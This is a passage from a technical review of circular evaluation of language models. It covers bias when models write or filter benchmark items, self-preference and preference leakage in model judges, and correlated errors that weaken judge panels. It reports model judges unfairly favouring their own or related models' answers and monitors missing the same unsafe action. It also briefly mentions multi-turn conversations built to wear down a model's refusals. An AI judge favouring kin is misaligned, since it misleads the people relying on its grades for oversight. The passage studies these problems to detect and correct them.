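An independent answer key should therefore remove most of the self-bias from this kind of test. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand software version rules, fits that prediction. Two separate programs check every answer, and no model did significantly better on questions from its own vendor. But with only 60 questions from each vendor, even GPT-4.1's 10-point lead on its own vendor's questions wasn't significant.

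Some of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, did relatively worse on the generated tests than on the human ones, whichever model had written them. The researchers attribute this to contamination of the human benchmarks, which would raise the baseline score. Results from a statistical detector supported this, flagging two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. However, the detector predicts a model's score on the human test from scores on synthetic tests, so it mostly repeats the original comparison. Contamination is still a plausible explanation, so a human-written test isn't automatically a neutral baseline. Contamination makes a model's self-bias look smaller than it is and the self-bias of clean models look larger.

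The remedy, also called Silencer, has several models write the test together. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and correct their answer keys after seeing the others' answers. Silencer then merges the models' tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged result.

In mathematics, this cut the average self-bias from 0.121 to 0.014 and raised the correlation with the human benchmark from 0.79 to 0.94. Most of the improvement came from merging. The topics, rewording and corrected keys together reduced the bias only to 0.100, simple merging lowered it to 0.022, and adding the weights lowered it to 0.014. Correcting the keys raised average label accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the errors remained, which is probably why it helped so little.

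Using more writers also reduced self-bias. With simple merging, it fell from 0.031 with three writers to 0.008 with seven. But the seven included two OpenAI models and three linked to Qwen, so they represent fewer than seven independent sources. The weights could also increase bias if most of the writers shared it, because the program would then give more weight to the tests that contain it.

### Comparing writers and targets in a matrix

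The obvious check is to compare a model's score on the questions it wrote with its score on the rest. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a test of how well models understand indirect and playful Chinese comments, GPT 5.5 scored 97.3% on its own questions and 63.0% on the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.8% and 59.7%, but Kimi K2.6 scored only 31.8% on its own questions.

These gaps look dramatic, but they mix self-bias with difficulty. GPT 5.5 may simply have written easy questions, and Kimi K2.6 hard or badly keyed ones. Separating the two requires a matrix in which every model takes every writer's test. In this invented example, three unrelated models write a test each:

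| Target | Rowan's test | Larch's test | Alder's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 88 | 71 | 69 | 76 |
| Larch | 79 | 71 | 60 | 70 |
| Alder | 73 | 56 | 63 | 64 |
| Average | 80 | 66 | 64 | 70 |

Rowan scores 18 points higher on its own test than on the other two, which suggests a strong self-bias. But Rowan is the best model and its test is the easiest. The following calculation removes both effects:

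$$\text{own score} - \text{target's average} - \text{test's average} + \text{overall average}.$$

Rowan's remaining advantage is 88 − 76 − 80 + 70 = 2 points. Larch and Alder each have an advantage of 5 points, although Alder actually scores lower on its own test than its average on the other two. (With so few models the method understates the advantage, because each model's score on its own test is also part of the averages.)

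*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) uses a simpler index: the average accuracy of the writer's family minus that of the other families. The index was close to zero for tests by GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, which the researchers took as confirmation that no family had an advantage. But the index does not account for how strong each family is. On Alder's test it would be 63 − 64.5 = −1.5, which would not reveal Alder's advantage.

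Averaging over models can also hide large individual effects. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of models that use external tools, models scored on average just 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own model family. The differences ranged from −19.0 for MiniMax-M3 to +28.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest. Excluding those tasks moved it from a clear second place to about level with third. The difficulty of each family's tasks may explain part of these differences, but GLM-5.1's leaderboard position changes whatever the cause.

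Small matrices can't support strong conclusions about self-bias. One way to test for it is to shuffle which target belongs with which writer and count how often a shuffled pairing gives an advantage at least as large as the real one. With four models there are only 24 pairings, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.042. With three, as in the invented example, it can't be lower than 1/6.

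*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) applies this test to an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The real pairing gave the lowest possible p-value, but the preference for text from the same family (+0.163) was almost as large as the preference for the model's own text (+0.203). This finding is tentative because the experiment covered only two families, but it is a reason to mark same-family cells in the matrix and examine them separately.

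### Filters that favour or penalise a model

A model can shape a test without writing any of it if its answers determine which questions are kept. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes physics problems that its researchers kept only if GPT-5 could solve them. The paper presents the problems as training data and warns that they would probably favour GPT models if used as a benchmark.

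Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in *JMedEthicBench*, a safety test based on Japanese medical ethics. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful requests. Another five models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, responded to them, and the researchers kept the 1,935 requests that at least two of the five refused. Models then turned these requests into longer conversations designed to gradually get a target model to comply. Because the requests were selected using refusals by the five responding models, those models' families might look safer on the test than they are.

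To check, Liu and colleagues compared the five families with three models from outside them. Scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is safer:

| Group | Models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the filter (Grok-4, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2) | 3 | 6.17 |

If the filter had given all five families a large boost, all five should have beaten the outsiders. Only Claude and GPT clearly did, and Liu and colleagues conclude that those two families are probably just safer. That may well be right, but the comparison can't rule out a smaller boost. A family could gain a point from the filter and still score below the outsiders because it is less safe to begin with. Three outsiders are also very few. The difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.30), and its 95% interval ran from 0.03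 to 2.11 points. (The two judges came from the GPT and DeepSeek families, which could also have affected the scores.)

Changing the filter and keeping the target the same would be more informative. For example, the researchers could reapply their rule without Claude's vote and see whether Claude models score lower on the requests that remain. They wouldn't need any new responses from the filter models.

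Liu and colleagues also tested whether models did better on conversations written by their own family. After correcting for each model's strength and each conversation's difficulty, Gemini and Qwen models did no better on these conversations, and Claude models scored 1.11 points lower. This is evidence against a familiarity advantage, though the Claude result may partly reflect a ceiling effect. Claude models already scored close to 9, so if Claude wrote milder conversations, other models' scores had much more room to rise than theirs.

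Other filters keep the questions that a model fails, usually to make a benchmark harder. These filters penalise the model used for filtering. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. No model rose in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and nearly all dropped several places, apart from the weakest, which could fall no further. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. On the two datasets where the researchers could check, stronger filters left more of the questions on which human annotators disagreed.

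Those models are small and old, but a recent experiment shows a similar pattern. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options and dropped every item that it guessed correctly in at least five of eight attempts. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku guessed correctly 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from chance. GPT-5.6, also given only the options, still got 51.5% right, so the filter had removed only the cues that Haiku could use.

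The filter also lowered other models' scores, and the drop tended to be larger for models that guessed like Haiku. The correlation between agreement with Haiku and the size of the drop was 0.89, or 0.58 without one outlier. Mistral's Pixtral Large agreed with Haiku most, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed less than most, so vendor names are a poor guide to which models' scores a filter will lower. An investigator should record which model did the filtering and whether the rule kept the items it got right or the items it got wrong, because the first rule raises that model's score and the second lowers it.

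### Using several writers

The best protection is to have at least three unrelated models each write part of the test from the same instructions, and to use an answer key that none of them produced. An investigator can then exclude the questions written by a target's own family from its score, as *DynamicMCPBench* does in its recalculated leaderboard. The scores still need the correction for difficulty, because each target is scored on a slightly different set of questions.

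Before running any targets, it helps to measure how similar each writer's questions are to one another and to the other writers' questions. If one writer's questions are very similar to one another, the investigator can ask that writer for more and keep the most varied. Xu and colleagues found that generating four times as many texts as needed was enough. High similarity is only a warning sign, so the investigator still needs the matrix to find out whether it affected any scores.

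Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *RoSE*, tested the round-robin idea against human-written data. Their aim was to choose the best generator of training data for languages with few human-labelled examples, and the method works as follows:

1. Each candidate generator writes a training set and a test set.
2. A small classifier learns from one generator's training set.
3. The classifier takes the test sets of all the other generators, but not the one from its own generator.
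4. The generator's score is the classifier's average result, and the highest score wins.

In 20 of 33 cases, covering eleven languages and three tasks, RoSE picked whichever of six generators did best on human-written tests. The next best method, always choosing the largest model, was right in 12. When RoSE chose wrongly, its choice was usually only slightly worse than the best generator, and on average its choice was 0.76 points worse.

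RoSE ranks generators, so its accuracy doesn't directly show how well it would score target models. It also excludes only a generator's own test set. Two of the six generators were Gemma models and two were Llama models, so RoSE still scored some classifiers on test sets written by a model from the same family as their generator. A version for detecting circular evaluation should also exclude test sets from related models.

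The method also relied on people more than its design suggests, because each generator received ten human-written examples per category before it produced any text. When Cegin and colleagues removed these examples, RoSE still beat random choice, but three simpler measures did better than it.

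## Checking grades given by a related model

Even a test with independent authors can give a misleading score if the answers are graded by a model related to the one being tested. Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing letters of complaint, have no answer key, so the grading model has to judge which answer is better and may favor the one most like what it would have written.

A judge can favour its own answers (self-preference) or answers from models trained on the output of a related generator (preference leakage). Preference leakage is easier to miss than self-preference because the judge and the model it grades are different, so someone has to trace the training data to find the link between them.

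### Judges that favour their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, a model doesn't get a higher figure just for writing well.

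All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias. On a sample of 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown.

How often a judge prefers its own answers is a much poorer measure of bias than the gap between its ranking of them and other judges' rankings. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also gave them an average rank of about 2. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, but still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

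The bias extends to relatives. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average mixes a judge's view of its own answer with its view of its sibling's, and Ansari and colleagues don't separate the two, but their figures are enough to do so. Let $e$ be the advantage a judge gives its own answer, compared with judges from other families, and $c$ the advantage it gives its sibling's answer. Then

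$$\frac{e + c}{2} = 1.27 \quad \text{and} \quad e - \frac{c}{7} = 1.22,$$

because the sibling is one of the seven other judges behind the 1.22 figure. The solution is about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. On average, then, replacing a judge with another model from the same family would remove very little of the bias.

These figures compare the judges only with one another. The researchers have not finished collecting doctors' ratings, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers highly.

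### Whether the favoured answers are simply better

Tasks that a program can check help show whether a judge is wrong to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) counted only cases where the judge's own answer was objectively worse than a competitor's. On one benchmark, eleven judges still chose their own answer in 40–68% of those cases. Open-ended tasks have no such check, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the majority vote of three unrelated models instead.

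Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, split the grading into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. On a coding benchmark, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but it wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The bias remained when the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, except among the easiest ones. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself over 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after an adjustment for its general strictness. The two Llama judges showed no such bias on the medical benchmark.

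Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a judge often grades badly on questions it couldn't answer, whoever wrote the answers. To control for this, they reran four earlier studies and compared the judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers on the same questions. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. The share was higher for some larger models. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65% of the vote, 23 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

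This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to, because the control uses only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose two models, Rowan and Larch, each get 80 of 100 questions right, and 10 of the 20 questions each one misses are the same. When Rowan judges the answers, it accepts half of the wrong answers to questions it missed and none of the wrong answers to questions it got right. It therefore gives itself 10 undeserved marks and Larch only 5, for scores of 90 and 85. Rowan treats the two models alike on the ten questions that both missed, so the control shows no self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' result suggests that only a small part of the bias comes from a model favoring its own answers because they are its own, but Rowan's score is still too high.

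### How the preference leakage experiment worked

The main evidence on students comes from *Preference Leakage*, the 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues also defined the three degrees of relatedness (same model, inheritance and same family). The experiment had three stages:

1. Generate the data. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. Train the students. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, which gave six students. They started from versions without instruction tuning, to avoid models that had already learned from some other teacher.
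3. Judge the students. Students with the same base model faced each other in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). The three generators served as the judges.

If both judges favour their own students, they will disagree about who won. Let $WR(i,j)$ be the share of wins that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$, and let $AVG(i,j)$ be the average of $WR(i,i)$ and $WR(i,j)$. The preference leakage score is

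$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i) - AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right).$$

Suppose judge A gives student A 60% of the wins against student B, and judge B gives it 40%. Judge A's figure is a fifth above student A's average of 50%. If there are no ties, student B gets 40% from judge A and 60% from judge B, so judge B's figure for its own student is also a fifth above average, and the score is 20%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%, for a score of 18.4%.

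Without ties, the formula reduces to $d / (4a(1-a))$, where $d$ is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and $a$ is the average of those rates. The score equals the gap when the students are evenly matched and is larger when one is much stronger. For example, a 20-point gap gives a score of 20% if the win rates are 60% and 40%, but 31% if they are 90% and 70%. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between pairs of similar strength.

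The score measures disagreement between judges, so it doesn't show which judge is right. If people would give student A 60% of the wins, as judge A does, then judge A is accurate and all the bias is judge B's. If people would give it 40%, the reverse is true, but the score is still 20%. The score can also miss a bias that the judges share. If two generators write in a similar style and both reward that style as judges, they will agree and the score will be close to zero.

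A run of positive scores suggests that the training data is the cause, whereas a single positive score could come from two judges that happen to have different preferences. If the judges' preferences were unrelated to the training data, they would favour each other's students about as often as their own, and some scores would be clearly negative.

To see which judges were at fault, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the majority vote of these three people, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o less, and LLaMA least.

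### How the bias varies

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were as follows. (Li and colleagues added Claude-3.5-Sonnet in a later round.)

| Pair of generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini-1.5 and Claude-3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
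| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude-3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

LLaMA scores near zero with GPT-4o and Claude but not with Gemini. Since LLaMA showed the least bias in the human comparison, most of its score with Gemini probably comes from Gemini's bias. But GPT-4o was the second most biased judge, so this doesn't fully explain its near-zero score with LLaMA. Perhaps GPT-4o and LLaMA write so similarly that neither judge strongly prefers its own student.

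Small differences in this table mean little because the scores depend on how the judges' instructions are worded. When Li and colleagues reworded them, the Arena-Hard score rose from 28.7% to 38.7% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and from −1.5% to 4.5% for those of GPT-4o and LLaMA.

The researchers then varied the relation between judge and generator, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

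| Relation between judge and generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, the judge's student wrote the training data for a new student. The bias was almost as large after this extra generation, even when the second round used different prompts. An investigator who checks only a target's immediate teacher could therefore miss a relation that matters about as much as using the same model.

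The reassuring results in the last two rows call for caution because the rows used different judges. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro judged the "same series" row, while the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro judged the "different series" row. A weaker judge makes more random errors, which push every win rate towards 50% and shrink the gap between judges, so the drop to 2.8% may partly reflect less reliable judging. The family result from Ansari and colleagues is another reason for caution, though it concerns answers that a sibling model wrote itself.

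The bias seems to depend mostly on the student copying the generator's text. The 23.6% score came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the generator's answers. The score fell to 5.2% when students learned first from human-written answers and then from the generator's choices between pairs of answers. When the student had no additional training and only saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt, the score was −2.7%.

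Mixing in other data reduced the bias but did not remove it. Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with human-written answers or answers from various other models, leaving 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the original generator. The measured bias rose with that share, and there was no clear level below which it disappeared. So a lineage graph should record how much of a student's training data came from each generator.

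The bias was smallest for mathematics questions and larger for programming and writing, where several answers can be acceptable. When judges explained their verdicts, it was also smaller on objective qualities such as completeness than on subjective ones such as fairness. The paper's results support this reading, although one sentence has the comparison reversed. Smaller students generally got higher scores, and the researchers suggest that these students learn little beyond repeated surface features such as format.

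Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on a real leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, and LMArena ranks models by people's votes. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. With only three models, a difference this small could have many other causes.

### What the judge responds to

Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from one of its own students. The judges did no better than guessing, with accuracy of 41–53% on single answers and 30–52% on pairs. However, a small language model trained as a classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Judges evidently don't need to recognise their students to favour them, so asking a judge whether it knows the author doesn't guard against this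 bias.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers had a Qwen model rewrite the answers before judging. It removed distinctive style, format or wording but kept the meaning:

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT-4o and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

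Removing style or format cut the score roughly in half for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, and by about a quarter for the LLaMA and Gemini pair. This supports the idea that students inherit a way of writing and the judge rewards it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one model rewrote all the answers. Its own style would make the students' answers more alike, and judges disagree less about similar answers.

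### Remedies

Li and colleagues tried five remedies on comparisons that people had already graded, so they could measure actual errors. Their measure, error bias, is how often the judge wrongly chose the answer it was suspected of favouring when people preferred the other one, minus the rate of the opposite mistake. If a judge makes the first mistake in 40% of cases and the second in 22%, its error bias is 18.

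| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.8 |
| Tell the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text first | 18.7 |
| Apply one correction to every verdict | 20.7 |
| Apply a correction based on similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, helped much. It uses a held-out set of comparisons to estimate the judge's bias in each kind of case, then adjusts the verdict. Applying a single correction to all cases made the results slightly worse, presumably because the bias varies with the kind of question.

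Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias only slightly and may not do so reliably. When Roytburg and colleagues tested it against their control, self-preference fell in some models but seemed to rise in Qwen models.

Paraphrasing's failure is surprising, given how much the rewriting experiment lowered the leakage score. Rewriting may bring the two judges' grades closer to each other without bringing either judge's grades closer to people's. A lower leakage score alone therefore doesn't show that a remedy works.

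(The paper describes these comparisons in two ways. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4. The appendix adds that the other came from GPT-4 itself, in which case the figures may mix preference leakage with self-preference.)

Using several judges also helps. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, the majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, though some bias remained. The judges' quality mattered more than the variety of families. Self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they marked each one separately.

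### Tests on current models

The judge models Li and colleagues used are now old. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) provide a less direct test with newer ones. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training conversations for an AI coach for dental hygiene students, then fine-tuned two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three open models scored the fine-tuned models on seven qualities.

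If Claude favours students trained on its writing, the scores it gives them should rise relative to GPT's as the amount of Claude-written training data grows. Across two students and seven qualities, this clearly happened in three of 14 cases, the reverse happened in six, and five showed no clear change. No quality showed the predicted rise for both students. DeShong and colleagues found no support for the idea that a model favours students trained on data it generated.

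This is weak evidence against preference leakage on current models. Claude wrote even the smallest training set entirely, so the students may have picked up its style from the first 1,000 conversations, and a constant preference would not show up as a rise. No student learned from a different generator, so the experiment lacks the comparison that Li and colleagues' design depends on. Any effect was also likely to be small, because the judges marked answers one at a time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is only related to the generator, not the same model.

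The scores are evidence against Claude giving its students a large bonus across the board. Of the five judges, Claude graded the fully trained students most strictly on staying within the facts of the scenario, and it was in the middle on correctness.

DeShong and colleagues also checked whether the Qwen and Granite judges favoured the student from their own family, and found no clear sign that they did. Training both students on Claude's text may have removed much of the difference between the two families' writing.

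### Training on data from several generators

A developer could also try to prevent the bias by drawing on several generators. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested what this does to a judge's self-preference. They fine-tuned Llama models on answers from one Llama model, from four models of different families, or from people, and then had them compare summaries of 100 news articles. The score is the model's average preference for Llama's summaries minus its preference for the others, so zero means no preference:

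| Fine-tuning data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One generator | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Several generators | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

The ranges cover generators of three sizes. All the fine-tuned judges had less self-preference than the originals. Judges fine-tuned on data from several generators did slightly better than those fine-tuned on data from one, and those fine-tuned on human data did best by far.

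The 8B judge trained on human data chose each source's summaries about half the time, including those written by people. The judge may have been fair, but it would have produced the same result if it had stopped distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. The scores also aren't adjusted for quality, so the original preference may have been partly due to better summaries.

The experiment also concerns judges, not the students they grade, so it doesn't show whether a student trained on data from four generators gets a fairer grade when one of the four is the judge. Li and colleagues' mixing experiment is more relevant to that question, and it suggests that the bias would shrink with the judge's share of the student's training data.

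For Wren, the invented office assistant, the best replacement for Rowan 2 would be a judge that is outside Rowan's family and was never trained on Rowan's output. Suppose the company has Larch grade the same 500 transcripts, and Larch marks 456 as safe where Rowan 2 marked 480. The gap could mean that Rowan 2 grades a related model too leniently or that Larch is too strict. If the two judges disagree on 30 transcripts, people can read those 30 to find out. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because even unrelated judges can miss the same fault.

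## Errors and traits that models share

A judge with no link to the target model avoids self-preference and preference leakage, but it can still make the same mistakes. Suppose Wren, the invented office assistant, pays an unsigned invoice, and Larch, the unrelated judge, also treats unsigned invoices as valid. Larch will mark the payment as safe. Such mistakes are correlated errors, meaning that two models make them on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

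### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took exam questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models picked the same wrong option. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so random guesses would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, most questions have nine wrong options. Random guesses would match 13% of the time, and the models matched 42% of the time.

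Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no published link between them. Finding such a pair would be good reason to test for undeclared lineage.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to see which features of a pair go with high agreement. Its coefficients imply these rates:

| Pair of models | Helm | Hugging Face |
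|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 62% | 46% |
| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | No data | 54% |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy, different companies | 74% | 45% |

Among models on Hugging Face, a common origin matters more than accuracy for whether two models share errors, but on HELM, which includes many commercial models, accuracy matters far more than the company. A tester who replaces a judge with an equally accurate one from another vendor may therefore gain very little independence.

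Faulty questions could explain part of the accuracy effect. If the answer key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer are scored as making the same error. Such questions account for a larger share of two models' recorded errors when the models make fewer real mistakes.

To see how this affects grading, Kim and colleagues used one model, the judge, to produce the answer key and scored the other models against it. Judges gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from the same company as the judge, and gave stronger models too little. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80, and matches the judge's wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions that both miss, so it scores 72. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80, and matches the judge's wrong answer on 6 of the 10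 that both miss. The key marks its other ten correct answers wrong, so it scores 86. The measured gap between the two models is therefore 14 points, although the true gap is 30.

### A similarity score that allows for chance

Counting only shared wrong answers leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions in the first place. Counting all matching answers has a different problem, which is that two accurate models match most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

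$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages over the questions. If only the final answers are available, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is simply the share of questions on which the answers match. The chance term is

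$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, $k$ is the number of options in a question, and the bar over the fraction means an average over questions. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

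Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Both are right on 70, and they give the same wrong answer on another 8, so they agree on 78%. By chance, they would agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 / 3 = 65.3\%$, so the score is $(0.78 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) = 0.37$. If each model were right on only half the questions, they would agree on 33% by chance, and the same 78% agreement would give a score of 0.67.

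CAPA's chance term treats every question as equally hard and every wrong option as equally tempting. In real exams, difficulty varies and some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models can score above 0 without a common ancestor. CAPA measures how similar two models are, but explaining the similarity takes other evidence.

Goel and colleagues used it to study nine judges, which marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama was the better model, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, including models outside its own family. After an adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35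 and 0.65.

They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. That matches the regression on Helm, although both studies rely on multiple-choice exams, and both results could reflect faulty questions.

### Judges of different kinds

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges that work differently make different mistakes. It examined two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. It compared each with three ordinary judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 5,003 grading decisions that people had also made.

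When Jev was wrong and most confident, the ordinary judges repeated its verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated those errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated that letting an ordinary judge take over the cases on which a decision model was unsure would beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

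These percentages cover only the errors that the decision models made most confidently, where agreement is likely to be highest. An "error" here means a disagreement with human graders. On the panels with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with people, and most graded lower than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated grading conventions could produce this pattern, so the models may have made some of the shared errors because they read the instructions the same way. Whatever the cause, adding another judge would not have brought the grade much closer to the human one.

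### How many judges a panel is worth

Testers often average the grades of several judges so that individual errors cancel out. How well this works depends on the correlation between the errors. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the error of the average of $n$ grades has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)r\right).$$

The average of $m$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

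$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, a panel of any size provides no more information than two independent judges. Adding one judge whose errors are unrelated to the others' helps more than adding several whose errors coincide.

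The formula assumes that the judges' errors are equally large and that the tester takes a plain average of numerical grades. A majority vote on pass or fail follows a different rule. The formula also ignores any bias that all the judges share, because a correlation only describes how errors vary around their averages. If every judge adds half a point to every answer, the correlation may be zero, but the panel's grade will still be half a point too high. (The 60% agreement on Helm and Goel and colleagues' $\kappa_p$ are different quantities from $r$, so they don't belong in this formula.)

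### When the outcome raises the correlation

The figure of 0.77 comes from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The three pairwise correlations between errors averaged 0.771, so the three models are equivalent to $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.771) = 1.18$ independent forecasters. Spiro concludes that they behave like a single noisy oracle.

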